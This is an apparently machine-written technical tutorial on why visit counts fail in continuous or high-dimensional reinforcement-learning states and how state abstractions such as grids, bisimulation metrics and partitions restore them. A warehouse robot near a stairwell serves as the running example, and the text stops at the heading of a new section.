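# State identity and visit counts when states are continuous or high-dimensional

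## What a visit count is, and why it fails when states do not repeat

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A visit count records how many times the agent has been in each situation. Exploration methods, proofs about how fast an agent learns, and a number of safety guarantees rely on these counts, which are useful only if situations repeat. Situations do repeat in a small maze, but when each one consists of real-valued measurements, a camera image or a stretch of text, almost none occurs twice, and the counts are no longer informative.

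### States, observations and policies

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) lists its four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not change the probabilities for the next state. A state must therefore contain everything about the environment's present situation that affects what happens next. The position of a moving trolley alone is not a state, because where the trolley will be in a second also depends on its speed.

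A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from state s when the agent takes action a first.

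Often the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state itself, and the observation may leave out part of the state. The standard extension for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and a function p(o | s), the probability of observing o when the environment is in state s (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*).

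With few states, an agent can store its values in a table with one entry per state or state-action pair. Aubret and colleagues note that practitioners commonly use neural networks instead when the state space is continuous or very large. This is called function approximation, because a function with adjustable parameters computes a value or an action for any input, including new ones.

The visit count N(s) is the number of times state s has occurred in the data so far, and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in s. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) call N(s) the empirical count in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Dividing N(s) by the total number of steps gives the fraction of steps spent in s. If the agent keeps to one policy in a finite environment that mixes well enough, this fraction settles to a fixed value.

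The occupancy measure is the corresponding quantity for a policy, as opposed to a log of data. In its discounted form it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

with the sum running over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. A count describes what happened in one particular data set, while an occupancy measure describes what a policy would do on average, whether or not anyone has run it. The vocabulary in the literature is treacherous here: Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use "occupancy counts" for what is plainly N(s, a).

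### What the counts are for

Visit counts matter because an average becomes more accurate with more samples. Suppose an agent estimates the mean reward of one action in one state by averaging the rewards from n independent tries. If the reward has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n, so its typical error is σ/√n. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whatever the rewards turn out to be, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

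Strehl and Littman turn this into an explicit interval. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05 the interval reaches 0.43 to either side after 10 visits, 0.14 after 100 and 0.043 after 1,000. After a single visit it reaches 1.36 to either side, which is wider than the whole range the rewards can take. By this bound, then, one visit establishes nothing at all. That figure deserves to be kept in mind, because one visit is what nearly every state gets once states stop repeating.

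The interval can guide exploration. Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB algorithm estimates rewards and transitions from the data, and computes action values as if each action earned an extra reward of β/√N(s, a), where β is a constant that sets how strongly the agent explores. An action tried four times gets a bonus of β/2, and one tried a hundred times gets β/10. The bonus therefore favors rarely tried actions, and it shrinks at the rate at which the estimate improves. The idea comes from the bandit problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines and there is effectively no state. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) describes the well-known rule for that problem, which adds √(2 log t / n(a)) to the estimated reward of machine a at time t.

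The square root in the bonus matters. Bellemare and colleagues cite a result by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus stays below β/N, for any β, can guarantee near-optimal learning in this setting. The reason, in outline, is that the error of the estimate falls like 1/√N, so a bonus that falls like 1/N soon becomes smaller than the error. An agent that had bad luck on its first few tries of a good action may then never try it again.

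The other use of a visit count is as a threshold. Strehl and Littman call a state-action pair known once the agent has tried it at least m times, where m is large enough to make the estimates accurate. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent acts within ε of the best possible policy on all but a limited number of steps. In outline, the agent's optimistic estimate of its policy's value is at least as high as the true optimum. If the policy keeps to known pairs, that estimate is also accurate, so the policy is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the agent is likely to reach an unknown pair, and this can happen at most m times per pair before the pair becomes known. Some safety guarantees also use a known set.

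The proof uses the number of states both to set m and to limit the number of bad steps, since only so many pairs can become known. The theorem therefore assumes a finite state space. With infinitely many states, the limit on bad steps would be infinite.

### A warehouse robot

A robot moves around a warehouse floor that measures 10 m by 10 m. Its state consists of its position, its heading and its speed, which ranges from 0 to 1 m/s. It carries a greyscale camera with a resolution of 84 by 84 pixels. There is an open stairwell along one wall, and beside it a strip of floor 0.2 m wide that the robot should avoid. The log so far holds 100,000 steps. To find out how well the robot has covered the floor, an engineer writes the obvious program, which uses a dictionary to count how many times each state vector occurs.

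At the end of the run the dictionary holds about 100,000 entries, and nearly all of them read 1.

If a quantity has a continuous distribution, the probability that it falls in an interval is the area under a density curve over that interval, so the probability that it equals any single value is zero. For any two steps in the log, given the robot's state at the earlier one, the probability that the later state matches it exactly is therefore zero. A log of 100,000 steps contains about five billion such pairs, and the probability that at least one pair matches is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is still zero. Each state's count is therefore 0 before the robot reaches it and 1 from then on.

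Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, note that in uncountable spaces the probability of visiting the same state twice can be zero. States can still repeat in some cases. A robot parked at a charging dock with its speed at exactly zero repeats its state until it moves, and a simulator that starts every run from the same spot repeats its starting state. The argument applies while the robot is moving, which is when an engineer would want to count visits.

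Computers round real numbers, which makes the number of states finite but still too large for this to make a practical difference. Near the 10 m mark, standard 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ m apart, roughly the width of a proton. The coarser 32-bit numbers are about a micrometre apart there, which allows ten million positions along each side of the floor. If heading and speed also get ten million values each, the robot has 10²⁸ possible states. If the 100,000 steps were spread evenly and independently over those states, the expected number of pairs of steps in the same state would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

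Real steps are not independent, and successive positions lie close together. But a robot moving at 0.1 m/s crosses a micrometre in ten microseconds, so even neighbouring entries in the log differ unless the robot has stopped. Raising the average count to 100 would mean dividing the whole state space into at most 1,000 pieces. That is much coarser than rounding, and it requires deciding which differences between states to ignore, which can't be chosen from the hardware's precision.

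### Images and clocks

The camera image is already discrete. It has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, so there are 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ (about 10¹⁶⁹⁹²) possible images, while the log contains only 10⁵.

This number overstates the problem somewhat, since almost all of those images look like static and no warehouse camera would ever record them. The images the robot could really take are a tiny part of the total, but sensor noise is still enough to make them differ. Suppose the robot photographs the same shelf twice from the same spot, and each pixel has a 99 per cent chance of matching, independently of the others. The chance that the two images match everywhere is 0.99⁷⁰⁵⁶, about 10⁻³¹. If each pixel has a 99.9 per cent chance of matching, that rises to roughly one in 1,200, which is still low given that the robot has not moved.

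Much of the difference between images is irrelevant to the task. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera sees trees moving outside the window, a clock and a television. Each of these makes every image new, although none matters for the robot's work.

They also showed that a time counter in the observation is enough to make visit counts fail. Their experiments used MiniHack, a suite of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, and NovelD, an exploration method that gives a bonus only when a state occurs for the first time in the current run of the task. MiniHack's observations include a counter for the time step, so when the full observation was used as the key, every step was a first visit and NovelD failed completely. Because the first-visit condition always held, it had the same effect as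 no condition. This is consistent with another of their experiments, on a simpler suite without such a counter, where NovelD and two related methods failed to learn without their count-based term.

The same happens to the β/√N bonus. If every count is 1, every step earns β, so the bonus no longer directs exploration. In a task that never ends, this constant raises the value of every policy by β/(1 − γ) without changing their ranking. In a task that can end, it favours policies that delay the ending.

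Henaff and colleagues got NovelD working again by choosing a part of the observation that repeats and counting only that. Counting the agent's position solved a task that required moving through several rooms, but failed on one that required using an object to freeze something. Counting the game's text messages solved the freezing task but failed on the one with several rooms. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) concludes that count-based bonuses do not scale to complex environments unless someone supplies task-specific knowledge, such as how to extract positions or messages.

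### Text that only grows

States can fail to repeat even when they are discrete. A language model, for example, writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the state is the whole text so far. This state is discrete, but every step makes it one token longer, so no state can recur within a single answer.

Across many answers to the same prompt, some states recur, mostly near the beginning. All answers share the prompt, and many share the first few words. Two answers that differ at the fifth token have no state in common afterwards, even if every later word is identical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Language is far more predictable than that figure suggests, but this makes states likely to recur only through the first sentence or slightly beyond.

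Researchers who count in text have therefore counted something smaller. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018) counts the text that the agent observes at the current step. One version of its bonus keeps the count throughout training and equals β · n^(−1/3), where n is the count, so it shrinks somewhat more slowly than 1/√n. The other resets the count at the start of each game and gives β only the first time a text appears. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) applies the 1/√N(s) principle to language models that reason step by step. The paper notes that the usual count adds up visits over many training episodes, whereas exploration within one chain of reasoning requires a measure of diversity inside a single trajectory. If the state is the full text so far, N(s) within one trajectory is 1 at every token, so any such measure needs a coarser definition of state.

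### Visited and learned about

Even if the repetition problem were solved and the robot's counts did accumulate, function approximation would cause a separate problem. In a table, a visit to one state changes only that state's entry, so the estimate for a state is an average over the visits to that state alone. The link between count and error depends on this property, which does not hold in a network.

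Suppose the robot uses a linear model that predicts the value of a state as w₁ + w₂ · d, where d is its distance from the stairwell in metres and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The usual learning rule changes each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's input. If the robot is half a metre from the stairwell and does better than predicted, with an error of +2 and a step size of 0.1, then w₁ rises by 0.2 and w₂ by 0.1. The prediction at half a metre rises by 0.25, as intended. The prediction inside the strip, at 0.1 m, rises by 0.21, though the robot has never been there. At the far side of the floor, 9 m away, the prediction rises by 1.1, more than four times the change at half a metre.

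A neural network has many more weights and usually behaves less crudely, but an update at one state still changes the prediction at another to the extent that the two predictions depend on the same weights. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the degree of this influence "interference". *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that the influence results from how the network is built, without anyone intending it, and that too much of it can make learning unstable.

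So an agent can learn about a state it has never visited. Usually that is the purpose of the network, since an agent that had to visit every image before acting on it would never act. But what the agent learns this way may be wrong. The robot's good experience half a metre out raised its estimate for the strip, the one place where half a metre matters so much. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this kind of transfer directly. It used a version of a video game whose internal state the experimenters could set, and put trained agents into situations they could not have reached in training but should have been able to handle. Deep Q-networks, which estimate action values from pixels, could fail there, even when the changes were plausible and nobody had chosen them to trick the network. A prediction for a state with a count of zero may therefore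 be good or bad.

The reverse also happens. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a deep Q-network that trains in one room and then in a second, where new learning erodes what it knew about the first. This forgetting does not lower the visit counts for the first room, since a count never goes down. The paper lists the usual reasons why reinforcement learning is prone to such forgetting. Successive observations are similar, so the network trains on long runs of similar examples. The policy keeps changing, which changes the mix of states. Most algorithms also train towards targets that they compute from their own current predictions, so the targets move too.

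The gap is more serious for some algorithms than for others. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured how far an update for one state affects others on a range of common benchmarks. Agents that learn values by temporal-difference methods, which train each prediction towards the reward plus the next prediction, ended up with weak interference between states, so their updates were much like those of a lookup table. Networks trained with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, changed their behaviour widely after an update at a single state. This seems to conflict slightly with the two-room example, because a deep Q-network is a temporal-difference method. The most likely explanation is that weak interference from each update can still add up to a large loss when the agent spends thousands of updates away from the first room. A visit count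 keeps more of its original meaning when the network behaves like a lookup table, but such a network generalises less.

Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and draw on them repeatedly, so a state visited once may be used in fifty updates or in none. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) describes a network trained to produce pseudo-counts, which are numbers that stand in for visit counts. The method also tracks how often training has drawn each stored state and gives priority to the less-used ones, because the network's output for a state that has just entered the buffer is not yet reliable. The number of times an agent has visited a state can therefore differ from the number of times it has trained on that state, and neither number is a measure of how accurate the network's prediction is now.

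### Equal observations, different states

Raw observations almost never match, and even when they do, the states that produced them may differ.

A single camera image does not show the robot's speed. A robot 0.1 m from the edge of the stairwell and facing it could be standing still, or it could be moving forward at 0.9 m/s and reach the edge in about a ninth of a second. The frame could be the same in both cases, apart from noise and blur, and a counter that uses the frame as its key would give them a single shared count. Blank walls cause the same problem with position, since two stretches of white paint a few metres apart can look identical. Other variables, such as the battery's charge or a gate closing behind the robot, never appear in the image. All of these are hidden variables, meaning parts of the state that the observation leaves out.

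This can happen even when another part of the system accounts for hidden variables. In the Atari experiments by Tang and colleagues, the policy received the last four frames of the game, a common way to let a network detect motion. The counting algorithm used only the latest frame, so two moments with the same picture but opposite motion shared one count, even though the policy received different inputs. That simplification may be reasonable for exploring a video game. On the strip beside the stairwell, however, a large count from a stationary robot would give false confidence about a moving one.

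Putting more history into the key fixes this but makes repeats rarer. Four stacked frames from the warehouse camera have about 10^67,970 possible values, compared with 10^16,992 for one frame. The full history leaves out nothing the agent has received, but like the growing text, it never repeats within a run. The text-game bonus counts only the current text, which makes repeats possible, but the same description of a room may appear before and after the player has found the key to its locked door. A better camera will not remove the conflict, because exact equality separates observations that differ only in irrelevant pixels and cannot separate states that differ only in a variable missing from the observation.

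### Measuring the revisit rate

Before relying on any count, it is worth logging one number: the share of steps whose key had already occurred earlier in the data. The key is whatever the counter uses, whether that is a state vector, an image or a text. The program keeps a set of the keys it has met, checks each new one against the set, and then adds it. For T steps with D distinct keys the result is

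revisit rate = 1 − D/T,

because each distinct key is new exactly once. The same two numbers also give the average count per distinct key, T/D, which equals 1 divided by (1 − revisit rate).

A rate near zero means that the counter does little more than number the steps. The bonus is constant and no threshold above one visit will be met. Tuning β will not help, so the fix has to be a different key or a different kind of count. It is useful to compute the rate within episodes, the separate runs into which many tasks divide, as well as over the whole log, because a time counter in the observation makes the rate within an episode exactly zero even if starting positions recur across episodes. Observations made of text that grows at each step show the same pattern.

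An intermediate revisit rate can still mean a low average count. The average key has occurred twice at a rate of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9. Ten occurrences still left an error of 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the interval above. The average count reaches 100 only at a rate of 0.99.

A revisit rate near one means that keys repeat, which can happen for several reasons. The agent may be covering familiar ground thoroughly. It may be standing still, in which case the rate collapses when one drops every step whose key matches the previous step's. Or the key may discard too much information. A faulty camera that delivered the same black frame 100,000 times would give a revisit rate of 0.99999. The rate is also an average over the whole log, so it can be high even when parts of the floor are rarely visited. If the robot spent 99,997 steps going up and down the same few aisles and three in the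 strip beside the stairwell, the rate could be very close to one, but the interval for a reward estimate in the strip would still extend 0.78 to either side, even with all three visits under one key.

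## Deciding when two states count as the same

A count for the warehouse robot can rise above 1 only if counting ignores some of the differences between states. An identity rule, usually called a "state abstraction", determines which differences to ignore by grouping states into cells, with one counter per cell. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) defines a cell's count as the sum of the counts of its states. In lecture slides for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna writes that the properties a state abstraction should have depend on what "irrelevant" means.

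### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A wrong merge gives one counter to two states that differ in a way that matters. Suppose the robot falls down the stairwell on one step in ten while it is in the 0.2 m strip, and never falls anywhere else. One cell covers the strip and the neighbouring aisle, and its 1,000 visits consist of 990 in the aisle and 10 in the strip. On average those visits include one fall, so the estimated fall probability is 0.001 per step. The 95 per cent interval extends 0.043 to either side, so its upper end is 0.044, well below the strip's true probability of 0.1. With its own counter, the strip would have 10 visits and an interval of 0.43 to either side, which is too wide to be much use but contains the true probability.

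More data of the same kind makes this worse, because the interval narrows around an average that is wrong for the strip. The cell's average also depends on how the robot divides its time between aisle and strip, so a new delivery route changes it.

A wrong split gives separate counters to states that are alike in every way that matters. If the counter also records the battery's charge in ten levels, and the charge makes no difference, each count falls to about a tenth and each interval becomes about three times as wide. Ali Taïga and colleagues analyzed the trade-off between splitting and merging for MBIE-EB, the algorithm with the β/√N bonus, when it runs on cells instead of single states. Their upper bound on the number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, so splitting every cell into ten raises it about a hundredfold. Merging cells lowers the bound, but the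 policy may then fall short of the optimum by up to 3g(η), where η is how much the rule allows states in one cell to differ and g is a function that rises from zero as η does.

A wrong split is easier to repair than a wrong merge. An engineer who finds that two cells should have been one can add their counts. Undoing a wrong merge requires the original log, because the engineer can't tell from a total of 1,000 how many of the visits were in the strip.

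### Observations, features and optimal behaviour

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adapting an earlier definition, calls one rule finer than another, and the second coarser, if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. This ordering is partial because some rules are neither finer nor coarser than each other. For example, a rule that distinguishes states only by position and a rule that distinguishes them only by heading each merge pairs that the other keeps separate.

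For an agent that uses only its current sensor reading, the strictest possible rule is to count two states as the same only when their observations are identical. This rule wrongly separates states that differ only in flickering pixels, and it wrongly merges states that look the same but differ in a hidden speed. The criteria below compare states, so hidden variables affect them too unless the agent adds recent steps to the observation. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that adding them typically restores the Markov property.

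A counter can treat two states as the same when they match on features that a designer has chosen. For example, the designer might choose position to the nearest half-metre, and the counter would ignore everything else. This rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it drops any feature the designer didn't think to include. Counting positions worked for one of the MiniHack tasks but was useless for another.

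Other criteria start from the decision problem. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranged five of them in a hierarchy, which a later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises. The table lists them from finest to coarsest. "Planning" means computing a policy from a model of the merged problem. Q-learning needs no model. After each step, it moves the estimated value of the action taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

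| Two states may share a cell if they agree on | Planning gives an optimal policy | Q-learning gives an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each cell | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may not settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed |
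| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last rule can fail even though it preserves the best action in each state. Suppose the robot is at a junction between two aisles. Driving forward is the best action in both, but it is worth 10 in the left aisle and nothing in the right. The rule merges the aisles, so both turns lead to the same cell and the robot has no reason to turn left.

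Walsh and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world whose four variables are the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour, and the penalty for taking it is larger the higher the colour already is. Preserving the optimal values of all actions required X, Y and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value required only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone required only X. But planning with X alone produced a suboptimal policy.

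These results concern whether the agent ends up with a good policy, not whether a high count indicates accurate estimates. For example, an action might earn 0.9 immediately in one state, and in another state earn nothing now but 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 0.9, so the rule based on optimal action values can merge the states. The shared estimate of the immediate reward then settles between 0 and 0.9 and is wrong for both states, however high the count.

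The rule that keeps the best action and its value is riskier still for an agent that explores. Driving straight on may be the best action, with the same value, both in the middle of a wide aisle and 0.3 m from the stairwell. Turning right is harmless in the aisle but takes the robot over the edge near the stairwell. The rule ignores that difference because an optimal robot would not turn right in either place, but a robot that is still learning will. Finding the cells for these rules also takes a "daunting" amount of time, as Walsh and colleagues concede, because it requires solving the original problem first.

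### Equal rewards and equal futures

The finest rule in the table is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each cell. This definition is circular because it refers to the cells it is supposed to produce. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) describes the procedure that resolves this. It starts with all states in one cell and splits them by reward. It then splits any cell whose states have different probabilities of moving to some cell, and repeats this until no cell can be split.

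If the robot's reward penalises lying at the bottom of the stairs, splitting states by reward separates the bottom of the stairs from the floor. The next round separates the states from which the robot can fall in one step, and the round after that separates the states from which it can reach one of those. Each further round goes back another step, so a difference in reward eventually separates states that lie many steps earlier.

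Exact bisimulation is too strict for most practical use. If the robot slips with probability 0.1 at one spot and 0.1001 at another, the two spots are not bisimilar. Such probabilities usually come from experiments, so a tiny change in an estimate can split a cell. More generally, exact rules cannot merge anything in environments where no two situations are exactly alike (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*), and the warehouse floor is such an environment.

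Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance. In its simplest form it is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

The term |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| is the difference in immediate reward between taking action a in s and taking it in t. P(· | s, a) is the distribution over next states after action a in s. W is the transport distance between two such distributions. Moving an amount m of probability from state u to state v adds m · d(u, v) to a total, and W is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The discount factor γ gives later differences less weight. Because of the maximum over actions, two states are close only if they are close under every action, including poor ones.

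Because d appears inside W, the formula has to be solved iteratively, starting with all distances at zero. The first pass gives the differences in immediate reward, the second adds the discounted differences one step ahead, and each further pass adds one more step. Ferns and colleagues weight the reward term by 1 − γ, which they call the natural choice for decision problems. This weighting keeps all distances between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. On that scale, with γ = 0.9, the error is below 0.01 after 44 passes.

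They also prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most d(s, t), using the unweighted form above. A distance of zero means that the states are bisimilar. A small change in the probabilities changes the distance only slightly.

Transport distance suits continuous states because it accounts for how close the next states are to each other. If two robots stand a millimetre apart and both drive forward, their next positions are also a millimetre apart. A measure that only compares the probability of each state would treat them as completely different. Ferns and colleagues tested a related alternative, total variation, on a grid of 25 squares. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high discount factors it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance rose. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), by the same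 researchers, extends the transport-based distance to continuous states.

### When the reward leaves out the fall

All of this depends on what the reward measures. Suppose the robot earns one point per step for staying connected to the network, and it stays connected even at the bottom of the stairs. From state s, in the aisle, it always remains upright. From state t, in the strip, it falls with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The rewards from both states are equal at every step, so the distance between them is exactly 0 and bisimulation merges the aisle with the strip.

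Now add the difference in safety cost, |c(s, a) − c(t, a)|, to the difference in reward. A fall costs 1, once, after which a crew puts the robot back on its wheels and everything continues as before. The distance between having fallen and being upright is then 1. To turn one next-state distribution into the other, a probability of 0.1 has to move across that distance, so the transport distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Multiplying by γ gives

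d(s, t) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A rule used for safety must therefore include the safety cost. Even then, a tolerance of 0.1 would merge the two states, so the tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest risk that should keep states apart, measured in the same units. If a fall incurs a safety cost of 1 on every later step because nobody rescues the robot, the distance between fallen and upright rises to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and d(s, t) rises to 0.9.

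The cost should also enter as a separate term. If the designer subtracts it from the reward beforehand, a shortcut that earns 1 and costs 1 looks the same as a detour that earns nothing and costs nothing. With separate terms, the two differ by 2.

### Control and steps apart

Two further criteria need no reward. One keeps only what the agent can control. A common way to learn it is to train an inverse model, a network that predicts the action taken between two successive observations. Trees outside the window do not help with that prediction, so the network need not represent them. A forklift crossing the aisle may not help either, since the robot does not steer it, but a counter that leaves out forklifts would count a clear aisle and a blocked one as the same state.

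The other criterion merges states that are only a few steps apart. Two points on opposite sides of a shelf may be close on the map but a long drive apart, so this criterion correctly keeps them separate. At the stairwell, however, it wrongly merges the safe floor with the edge, because a robot moving at 1 m/s crosses the whole strip in a fifth of a second, which is only a few steps. The number of steps also depends on the direction of travel, because the robot can reach the bottom of the stairs almost at once but can't get back up.

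Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) combine an inverse model with temporal contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish consecutive observations from non-consecutive ones. They prove that a set of conditions is sufficient for a Markov representation, and their training procedure approximately satisfies those conditions. The procedure needs no reward signal, which helps when rewards are rare, but for a safety count someone has to supply the information about danger separately.

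### Why "closer than ε" is not an identity

Treating two states as the same whenever the distance between them is less than some tolerance ε does not define cells, because closeness is not transitive. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, but A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are far apart. For example, if points lie every 5 cm along a line from the middle of the floor to the stairwell and ε is 6 cm, each point is within ε of its neighbours. Counting neighbours as the same state would therefore make the middle of the floor the same state as the edge of the stairwell. The tolerance alone doesn't determine which states should share a counter.

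Partitioning the state space makes sameness transitive, because each state belongs to exactly one group. Rounding each coordinate creates such a partition by grouping states with the same rounded values. Ferns and colleagues instead pick seed states, gather the states within ε of each seed, and assign each state to only one cluster. Two states in a cluster may be up to 2ε apart, and the clusters depend on the choice of seeds. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces a class of transitive abstractions and reports that the optimal ones can be computed efficiently.

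Any partition separates nearly identical states that lie just either side of an edge, while states at opposite ends of a cell share a counter. This does little harm if the edges fall where the difference between states matters. On the warehouse floor, one edge should be 0.2 m from the stairwell, however wide the other cells are.

The guarantees for such clusters can be weak. Ferns and colleagues show that a cluster's value differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε/(c(1 − γ)), where c is the weight on the reward term. With γ = 0.9, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, while values range from 0 to 10. A bound based on average distances within clusters was much tighter in their grid experiment.

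Graded similarity weights each past visit by its distance d from the current state, so there is no need to decide whether two states are the same. For example, a visit might add 1 − d/ε to the current state's count if it lies within ε, and nothing otherwise. With ε = 0.1, past visits at distances 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 add 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, for a count of 2.5. The weight falls gradually to zero at ε, so the count doesn't jump there.

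Fractional counts lose the ordinary meaning of a visit count. For example, a hundred visits at a distance of 0.09 give a fractional count of 10. If the agent averages the rewards from those visits, the random error is that of 100 samples, and there may also be a bias of up to 0.09 because the visits were to slightly different states. The count of 10 measures neither the random error nor the bias. One visit can also raise the counts of many states, so the counts no longer add up to the number of steps, and a proof that relies on a finite number of cells reaching a threshold does not carry over directly. These problems hardly matter for an exploration bonus, but a partition is easier to justify for a safety threshold.

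### Bisimulation without a model

The main objection to bisimulation is that its definition uses the true rewards and transition probabilities. The agent lacks these, and would not need to count visits if it had them. The 2022 survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* places bisimulation among the rules for planning, where the model is available. Ferns and colleagues assume a fixed, known decision process, and they say that computing all pairwise distances, as they did for their grid, is not practical. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

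An agent can instead learn the distance from data, and some neural-network versions do this. Learning it answers the objection about computing time better than the one about knowledge. If the robot falls on one step in ten in the strip, it has a 35 per cent chance of making ten visits without a fall, and it needs 44 visits before that chance drops below one per cent. Until the first fall, nothing in the data justifies separating the strip from the aisle, so a learned distance may merge them just when the count is supposed to make the robot cautious.

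An agent cannot normally compute the bisimulation distance from scratch, but for safety, an upper bound on it can be enough. Suppose the engineer knows that reward and cost together change by at most L per metre, and that two robots taking the same action do not drift further apart. Then two positions x metres apart differ by at most Lx now, γLx on the next step, and so on, which adds up to Lx/(1 − γ). With L = 0.1, x = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the distance is at most 0.05, and the engineer gets this bound without estimating any transition probabilities. The assumption fails at the stairwell, where the cost jumps, but the engineer knows where the stairwell is and can put a boundary there by hand. Bisimulation is therefore most useful as a standard for judging simpler rules.

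### Choosing a rule

The rule for deciding when two states are the same depends on what the count is for. The five rules in the hierarchy are for learning a good policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024), which covers judging one policy from data collected by another, had to introduce its own conditions for what is irrelevant. If the warehouse manager only wants to know which parts of the floor the robot has covered, the count is for coverage. If the robot may enter an area only after enough visits show that it seldom falls there, the count is for a safety threshold.

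The next step is to list the differences that matter for that use. For coverage, position is enough. For the threshold, the list includes distance from the stairwell, heading, speed and anything that changes the wheels' grip, such as a wet floor. The battery's charge can be left out if it affects neither the movement nor the cost.

The next step is to choose the coarsest criterion that preserves everything on the list. This is a grid of positions for coverage, and approximate bisimulation with the safety cost included for the threshold. A set of features can replace the bisimulation if an engineer can show that it is at least as fine. Both counters can use the same log.

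If the resulting counts are too low, merging more states can be reasonable when the aim is a good policy from limited data. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical test for choosing how coarse to be. Such a test can only detect differences that appear in the data. After three visits to the strip with no falls, it would probably give no reason to keep the strip separate. The engineer should keep it separate anyway and collect more data there, in a simulator if the real stairwell is too dangerous.

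## Counting in hand-chosen ranges of features

Once an engineer knows which differences between states matter, the simplest way to count is to cut the range of each relevant variable into intervals and keep one counter for every combination of intervals. The engineer picks the variables, sets a lower and an upper limit for each, and chooses the width of the intervals. A program then goes through the log and adds one to the counter of the cell that each state falls in. For a variable x with lower limit x_min and interval width h, the number of the interval is

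⌊(x − x_min) / h⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With intervals of 0.5 m, a robot 3.7 m from the left wall is in interval 7. The interval numbers together form the key, and a dictionary needs to store only the keys that occur.

Suppose the warehouse engineer counts visits using floor squares for position, 8 headings and 4 speed bands. The usefulness of the counts then depends on the size of the squares.

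| Side of a floor square | Number of cells | Average visits per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3,200 | 31 |
| 0.5 m | 12,800 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 m | 320,000 | 0.3 |

With 0.1 m squares, most cells stay empty, so the counts are nearly as uninformative as counts of exact states. With 1 m squares, Strehl and Littman's interval puts the average reward observed in a typical cell within 0.24 of the true average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the true average is for the whole square, and rewards at places a metre apart may differ by more than 0.24.

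### How wide a cell should be

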